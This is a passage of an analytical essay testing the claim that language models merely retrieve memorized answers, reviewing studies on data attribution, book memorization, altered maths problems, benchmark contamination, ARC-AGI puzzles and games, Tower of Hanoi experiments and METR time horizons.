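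To test their method, Ruis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training without 2,000 of them. The model answered 57% of the test questions correctly when the removed examples were chosen at random, and 38% when they were the ones the method scored as most influential. The method therefore identifies examples that affect the model's answers, at least in a short final stage of training. Repeating the main training run to make the same check would be too expensive.

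The estimates for Command R need stronger assumptions. They ignore most of the attention part of each layer and leave out the final training on example answers, although the models that wrote the solutions had been through that training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that recent studies have found that influence estimates for LLMs can correspond only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data.

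One of Ruis and colleagues' results raises a similar doubt. When both models answered the same question, the correlation between their influence scores averaged only 0.02. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model learns from more abstractly related documents, but noisy estimates of influence would also produce such a low correlation.

The sample was also small, covering only one token in 400 if the models trained on a trillion tokens. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, which would reverse their conclusion. They consider this unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and because simple sums are not rare. This is a reasonable reply for the sums, but less so for the exact numbers in a slope question.

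### Whole books inside a model

LLMs do store some text word for word. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, since a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would reach only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$.

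Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers' program only had to add a chapter heading whenever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) had a related model reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from the book's first 500 tokens. They also found that popular books, which the training data probably repeat many times, are easier to extract.

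Most books are not stored like this. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from a collection of nearly 200,000 books in its training data. For most of the 200 books tested, less than 2% of the text could be extracted.

However, exact matching misses some stored text. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026), researchers could extract 1.42% of Wikipedia passages from the open model OLMo 2 32B when they required an exact match, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

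Short passages cause the opposite error, because a good model can predict them without having memorized them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked the next ten tokens. The model got all ten right for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent recall was therefore prediction.

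The same comparison can reveal memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, Llama 3.1 70B gave 50-token passages a probability of only about $10^{-21}$, which was still higher than it gave to comparable text it had not seen. So the share of extractable text is a minimum for how much a model has memorized. It doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary answers come from memorized text, which is what LeCun's claim is about.

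### When a familiar phrase causes an error

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*, looked for effects of memorization in written reasoning. They used a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose training data are public. For each token in a solution, they took the model's 20 most probable choices and checked whether it assigned higher probabilities to those that more often followed the preceding words in the training data.

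In one case, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appeared in a list. It wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times", and "appearing 5" is a common phrase in the training data. The researchers attribute up to 67% of wrong tokens to familiar phrases of this kind. But they assigned each wrong token to whichever of three possible sources of memorization scored highest, even if all three scores were low, so the 67% is not the share of errors that memorization caused.

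The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems also fell from 82.0% to 25.6% when the researchers used longer numbers, decimals or binary. This suggests that its procedures work less well on unfamiliar inputs, although these changes make the arithmetic harder.

### Influence studies of reasoning models

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied a model that, unlike Command R, was trained to reason at length. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 examples with long solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, then applied influence functions to it. Difficult mathematics problems helped the model with both mathematics and programming. A mathematics problem is unlikely to contain the answer to a programming task, so this suggests that the model learned methods useful for both. Passages where a solution tried another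 approach after reaching the right answer also helped.

Kou and colleagues then replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming tasks with easy ones. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 10% to 20%, which is only three more problems out of 30. Its score on a programming test rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. The study covers only the added examples, so it can't show what the model had already learned from its original training data.

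Reinforcement learning makes tracing even harder, because the model learns from its own attempts, which change as it improves. *RL-IF* (2026) points out that most tracing methods assume a fixed set of training data, and it estimates how one attempt affects later rounds of learning. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores each attempt by whether it pushes the parameters in the same direction as a set of reference examples. Both methods trace a skill to the model's earlier attempts, but not to the human texts that made those attempts possible.

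## Altered school problems and ARC puzzles

Tracing an answer to its sources requires the training data, which most AI companies keep secret. But researchers can test the retrieval claim without that data by asking questions on which recall should fail. They can change details that shouldn't matter in a familiar problem, or set a task that nobody has set before.

Both approaches have a weakness. Altering a problem can make it harder as well as less familiar, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model was reciting. A new kind of task doesn't stay new, because developers can train models on similar tasks.

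### School problems with new names, new numbers and small kiwis

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They tested 25 models on these versions. They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and a version with a remark that has no effect on the answer.

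The last row of the table describes one of their problems. The other rows give the same problem without the remark, and with a new name and new numbers made up here as illustrations.

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. How many has he picked? | 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 |
| New names | Maya picks 44 plums on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. | 190 |
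| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 47 on Saturday and, on Sunday, twice Friday's number. | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
| Irrelevant remark | As in the plain version, but five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small. | 190 |

Two of the models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B, subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, for a total of $31. An added condition lowers the rate to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. A second added condition takes 25% off bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

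These are the percentages of correct answers for six of the models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | One extra condition | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
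| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names in the problems made little difference, though changing the numbers had a larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that LLMs imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. This is close to LeCun's view that a system can seem brilliant until someone changes the question.

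### How much the drops prove

The drops caused by new names and numbers may be mostly chance. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues made this objection in 2025. The original score comes from only 100 questions, so it is itself uncertain, but the statistical test in the study treated it as exact. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard error of

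$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}},$$

which is 4.1 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B at $p = 0.791$. Gemma's drop of 7.9 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. GPT-4o's drop of 0.1 points is negligible.

Gemma's best and worst scores on the 50 versions also differed by more than 12 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But the standard deviation of the scores was 3.0 points, less than the 4.1 that the formula gives for chance alone.

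Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem solves every version of it, so a true reasoner's success on each version is not a separate chance event with probability $p$. This reply is partly convincing because the steps are the same in every version, but it makes little allowance for occasional mistakes. Gemma got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3% on the altered ones. On problems with four calculations, that difference alone would lower the score by about two points.

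Of the 25 models, 21 did better on the original problems. This suggests some contamination, but it is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because all the models answered the same 100 questions and many are closely related.

No statistical correction, however, can remove the drop from 79% to 22% seen with the irrelevant remark. Some of the models did no better even when shown eight worked solutions to the same problem without the remark. The best defense of the models is that every fact in a school problem normally matters, so a solver has reason to look for a use for it. Some of the remarks are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and many people might leave out the donated ones. Without human scores on these problems, it is hard to say how much of the drop reflects a failure to understand.

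### Adding in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the conventions of a task instead of its details. One example is addition in base nine, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry is worth nine instead of ten. To add 25 and 37, you add 5 and 7 to get twelve, which is one nine and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63, whereas in base ten it would be 62. Children learn the same method for base ten, so a model that has learned the method in general should be able to add in both bases.

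GPT-4 did not. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, when the researchers asked it to think step by step. For the last row, they checked that it had understood the instructions by asking it only for the next number. In base nine, for example, 20 comes after 18.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
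| Four-digit sums | 24.0 | 14.6 | 83.4 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10. So familiarity with the base mattered more than its closeness to 10, as LeCun would expect. But a single worked example raised the base-8 score from 60.2% to 97.3%. GPT-4 evidently had a method for adding in base 8 and often failed to use it without an example.

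The pattern was similar in most of the study's other tasks. GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 73.5% of short programs in Python, which counts the items in a list from 0. When the researchers told it to count from 1, it got 24.8% right. It was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a chess opening was legal, but only 53.6% accurate when the knights and bishops were swapped at the start. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

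Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the changed tasks may be harder. Sums in base nine have slightly more digits on average, and people would also be slower and less accurate in an unfamiliar base. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite. GPT-4 did better than chance on most of the changed tasks, so it had some general skill, but it relied partly on habits that worked only under the usual conventions.

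Neither study includes a model from 2025 or 2026, so the low scores come from LLMs that are now several generations old. The first reasoning models had already closed most of the gap, since o1-preview scored between 92.7% and 96.0% on every version without an irrelevant remark. LLMs have since helped to prove famous conjectures, and a model that can do that can very probably add in base nine. That is an inference from harder tasks, though, and o1-preview had trouble with the irrelevant remarks, so a model that does well on hard problems may still be unreliable on easy ones.

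### When the answers are in the training data

Researchers alter problems because of contamination, which means that a model may have seen the original problems and their answers in training. The clearest recent example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. The projects are public, so the human fixes are also public and may be in the model's training data.

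OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's researchers considered almost impossible. One of these concerned Django, a popular tool for building websites. The hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting in version "4.1 or 4.2".

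The researchers then had GPT-5 question three models about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced some fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Given only the number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the bug report and the exact lines that the fix changed.

Many of the tests were also unfair. OpenAI had experienced programmers examine 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of the flawed problems had tests that either required a detail the description left out, such as the name of a function, or checked for something outside the described task. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model that had never seen the fixes would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Close to that limit, a model can improve mainly by remembering what the tests require.

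The research organization Epoch AI still runs the benchmark but labels it "Flawed". According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its testers delete each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix.

This is plain retrieval, and it happened in programming, one of the two fields that LeCun exempts from his claim. It shows that a high score on public problems isn't enough to establish whether a model retrieved its answers, but it doesn't show that models solve most programming tasks by retrieval. A better test would need problems that nobody outside the testing organization has seen.

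### A new rule for every puzzle

François Chollet, a French AI researcher, designed such a test in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough training data. A chess program that has played millions of games may be unable to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, if two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less experience and built-in knowledge is more intelligent.

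His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples and apply to a new grid. The puzzles need no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. In this simple puzzle in the same style, G is a green cell, Y a yellow cell and a dot an empty one:

```
               input               output

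 example 1     G G G               G G G
               G . G               G Y G
               G G G               G G G

 example 2     G G G . G G G       G G G . G G G
               G . G . G . G       G Y G . G . G
               G G G . G . G       G G G . G . G
               . . . . . . .       . . . . . . .

 question      . . . . . . . .
               G . G . G G G G          ?
               G . G . G . . G
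               G G G . G G G G
```

Example 1 fits several rules, such as "colour every empty cell yellow" or "colour the middle of each green shape yellow". Example 2 rules out both, because the shape on the right, which is open at the bottom, stays unchanged. The rule must be to fill only the spaces that green cells completely enclose. In the question, the shape on the left is open at the top, so only the two cells inside the rectangle on the right turn yellow. The solver has to get every cell of the output right.

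ARC now has three versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but has harder rules, many of which combine several steps. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games, which Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARC-AGI-3* as unfamiliar, turn-based environments that an agent has to explore. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and keeps some of the puzzles and games secret.

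People do well on all three versions of ARC. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles of the first version scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, but a typical person may not solve them all. People can also complete every game in the third version.

### How the scores rose

LLMs did badly on the first version of ARC for years while they mastered other tests. The best result in June 2024 was 39%. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-preview scored over 75%, according to The Decoder. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, from ARC Prize's *Results*.

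| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5 | 92.5 | 7.78 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5 | 95.0 | 99.95 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
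| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |

Models are unlikely to be recalling the answers to the hidden puzzles, but they may have practised on many similar ones. The Decoder reports that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic. Some models' reasoning also suggests such practice. The prompts write each colour as a digit, and these models have named the right colours without being told which digit stands for which.

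Small systems built only for ARC can solve many of its puzzles through such practice alone. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer trained only on the puzzles, with no text, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the public puzzles of ARC's first version. Vakde points out that every concept in those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. On the second version, the system scored only 7%.

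*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that searches for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. A moderate ARC score is therefore not proof of general intelligence, nor is it a sign of retrieval, since this program has no store of solved puzzles to draw on.

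The foundation's yearly competition shows what specially built systems can do without the largest models. Entries must run offline on limited hardware. The 2025 winners, a team from NVIDIA, adapted a model with 4 billion parameters to the task and scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

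Another top entry relied on an elaborate system built around its LLM. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes how several copies of an open model each write a program to transform the grids and test it on the examples. Another copy then inspects and revises their answers. One of the versions he submitted for each test also used reinforcement learning on earlier attempts. His best ARC-AGI-2 score was 87.22%.

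LeCun can reasonably say that such a system is no longer a pure LLM, but the LLM in it still has to write a program for a rule it has never seen. Retrieval with small changes doesn't explain how it does that for most of the hidden puzzles.

### Games without instructions

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. Later that spring, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to ddxgz's blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By then the best models had largely mastered the earlier versions. In November, Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7% of the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles but still scored only 2.55% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently doesn't carry over to the games by itself, which supports the suspicion that some of that skill came from practice.

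Part of the early failure came from the test's *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, which is shortened when the game gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6's score in July. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that a more elaborate agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The first scores understated these models' ability, but the models needed help keeping track of what they had already tried.

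The help mattered less with GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its best score on games outside the public set was 62.7% under the Standard harness, for $26,000, and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter, for $19,000. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the early scores, which were almost zero six months earlier. Of the benchmark's 135 games, 110 are not public, so the cheaper run cost at least $170 per game. People in the foundation's study received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

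The foundation also counts moves, since Chollet's definition is about efficiency. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves for each level among those who finished it. Under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A system that only tried moves at random, or replayed moves from other games, would need far more.

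However, this comparison leaves out Astra's training before the game. Astra was probably trained on more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and possibly on many similar games. Chollet's definition counts that experience too, so Astra matched people at learning these games but not at learning from little data overall. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

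### World models written as notes

The games bear directly on LeCun's claim about world models, because a player has to find out what each action does and use this to plan. In its notes on one game, Astra recorded its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing. In another, it wrote a plan as a series of changes to the lengths of moving parts, extending one, retracting another, then shortening the first again. The notes also contained the rules it had worked out for how objects interact.

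Astra went further when it had a tool for running programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a route, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols move. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Its model of the game is a transition model, which is what LeCun means by "world model". Other systems are designed to build one. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a system called Tycho can build a program of the game's rules, test it against the evidence and use it to plan. It scored 100% on the 25 public games for $2,986, or about $120 per game.

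Astra wrote the programs itself, for games it had not seen, which weakens the objection that the programs deserve the credit rather than the LLM. It had no such tool in the foundation's two ordinary harnesses, and its scores there are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. Those scores also count against the claim that LLMs only retrieve, because the rules of a hidden game are not in any document the model could recall.

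A better reply for LeCun is that the games run on small grids, their rules never change, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Astra could therefore describe a whole game in a few lines of symbols, and LeCun already grants that LLMs are good at manipulating symbols. Physical events, such as a cup sliding off a wet table, don't come with such a description.

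## The Tower of Hanoi and long software tasks

LeCun has another argument, which applies even to problems made entirely of symbols because it depends only on the length of the answer. An LLM writes one token after another, and any of them could be a mistake that spoils the rest. Suppose each token has the same independent chance $e$ of being such a mistake, and the model can never recover from one. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is right with probability

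$$P = (1-e)^n,$$

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, though he conceded that independence was a very strong assumption.

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test because researchers can make it as long as they like. A stack of disks stands on the first of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. These are the seven moves for three disks, where 1 is the smallest. Each row lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

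```
            peg A    peg B    peg C
  start     3 2 1    -        -
  move 1    3 2      -        1
  move 2    3        2        1
  move 3    3        2 1      -
  move 4    -        2 1      3
  move 5    1        2        3
  move 6    1        -        3 2
  move 7    -        -        3 2 1
```

You have to move all the other disks to the middle peg before you can move the largest one, and then move them again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so $n$ disks need at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the ten-disk puzzle $0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$ of the time. With 99.99% it would succeed about 90% of the time, and with 99% almost never.

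### Where the formula breaks down

The formula sets no fixed limit on length, because the limit depends on the error rate $e$. The chance of success falls to one half at about $0.69/e$ steps, which is 690 steps for an error rate of 0.1% and 6,900 for 0.01%.

The success rate also depends on whether errors are independent. A model that makes one error per thousand moves makes about one error per attempt at the ten-disk puzzle, and if the errors are independent, 36% of attempts contain none. If the model instead makes ten errors in one attempt out of ten and none in the other nine, its average error rate is the same, but it succeeds 90% of the time.

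The least realistic assumption is that a model can't recover from its mistakes. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten, the rate of uncorrected mistakes drops from 0.1% to 0.01%, and success at ten disks rises from 36% to 90%. A reasoning model can check a draft before answering. An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and fix the line. However, an early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which makes a long answer less likely to be correct than the formula predicts. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

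### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues ran such an experiment at Apple, described in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini on four puzzles, and compared two of them with similar models that answer without long reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, usually with a limit of 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

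| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where reasoning models fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line with one gap | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
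| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks by moving only the top blocks | Grows roughly in line with $n$ | About 30 blocks |

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. The reasoning models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size where they failed completely they began to write less, even though they were well below their token limit. The drop was most pronounced in o3-mini.

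Shojaee and colleagues then changed the prompt to include a method for solving the puzzle. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, but the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out exact steps, not just finding them.

That conclusion is reasonable for the Tower of Hanoi, though the models probably knew the method already, so supplying it added little. Shojaee and colleagues answer this objection with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle that gave the same result. But the method they supplied for that puzzle is to try every possible move and back out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to do a long search, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can follow simple instructions.

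DeepSeek-R1's "collapse" on the Tower of Hanoi is also less strange than the word suggests. Its success rate fell from 18.2% with eight disks to zero with nine, which is roughly what LeCun's formula predicts. Each extra disk about doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate per move roughly squares the chance of success. If the errors were independent, 18.2% success with eight disks implies an error on 0.67% of moves. At that rate, the formula predicts 43% success with seven disks and 3% with nine, which is less than one success in 25 attempts on average.

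A steady error rate can't explain all the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before the 50th move with twelve. It also solved five-disk Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost every time, but went wrong around the fourth move in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with three or more pairs are rare on the web, so the models may seldom have seen one in training, an explanation that fits LeCun's claim that they only retrieve.

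Another possible explanation for the difference is that the Tower of Hanoi never requires the player to look ahead, because a simple rule gives the next move from the current position. River Crossing offers several moves at each point, and some lead to trouble only later. It is therefore the better test of planning, and these models from early 2025 failed it at a size that a patient person can solve with pencil and paper.

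### Output limits, impossible crossings and a request for a program

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blames the experiment's design for the failures. One objection is plainly correct, because River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked the models wrong for not finding one. They have since removed those cases. They point out that the models had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves, so the correction doesn't change the main result.

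The objection about output limits is weaker. A Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and eight disks need only about 2,550. In the revised reply, Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that the models decide to stop. In an informal replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

This may explain why the models wrote less on the largest puzzles, but not why they made illegal moves. If they had only been saving space, their lists would have been incomplete but correct as far as they went. With eight disks, the first error typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks after about 100 of the 1,023.

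Shojaee and colleagues also showed that DeepSeek-R1's errors were mistakes about what to do next, not just the result of random token choice. LLMs normally pick each token partly at random, so a good model will occasionally pick a poor token. When DeepSeek-R1 was made to always pick the most probable token, it still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier.

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to write a function that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of listing its 32,767 moves themselves. Accuracy was very high, and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm figures. But the function is a standard textbook programming exercise, so the models may well have recalled it. Their success is therefore weaker evidence against the retrieval claim than a correct list of moves would be.

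Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out a long chain of reasoning by itself, just as a teacher may ask for a calculation by hand when a computer could do it. That is a fair aim, but they did not compare the models with people, and few people could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake unless they had the disks in front of them or kept a careful record.

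### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave the model such a record. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no long reasoning. They made a separate request to the model for each move, giving it the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the following request. The model never saw the rest of the history, which would make its output less and less reliable as it built up in a single long answer.

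The researchers also had the model answer each request several times. They accepted an answer once it was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer (the worst case), the step comes out right with probability

$$p_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a single vote per step, the chance of a perfect run over a million steps is about $10^{-456}$. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even far longer puzzles would need only a few more votes per step.

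Voting works only if the model doesn't repeat the same mistake each time. In two runs on 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, and here that independence makes them easy to remove by voting. The independence wasn't perfect, and one step took 18 rounds of votes. Very long or badly formatted answers were wrong much more often, so the researchers discarded them. This also reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

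This result refutes the claim that a long chain of LLM outputs must fail. It isn't a counterexample to LeCun's claim about planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and an ordinary program passed on the positions and counted the votes. LeCun would also say that the whole system is no longer a pure LLM. But for each request, the model had to give the position that a move leads to, which means predicting the next state from a state and an action. GPT-4.1 mini did so correctly about 999 times in 1,000, in a world whose rules are simple and fully stated.

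*LEAD* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping to study how models can recover from errors. It records the move and the position separately, so the researchers can tell whether a model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces. Of these two errors, only choosing the wrong move might be a failure to plan.

### How long a task an agent can finish

Few real jobs divide neatly into a million small steps with one right answer each. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how well LLM agents do on longer work, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple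 form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $b$ sets how steeply success falls. At $t = h$ the agent succeeds half the time, and $h$ is called its *50% time horizon*.

The horizon has grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) put it at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about 110 minutes for o3. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original chart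 showed the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which adds much longer tasks, finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

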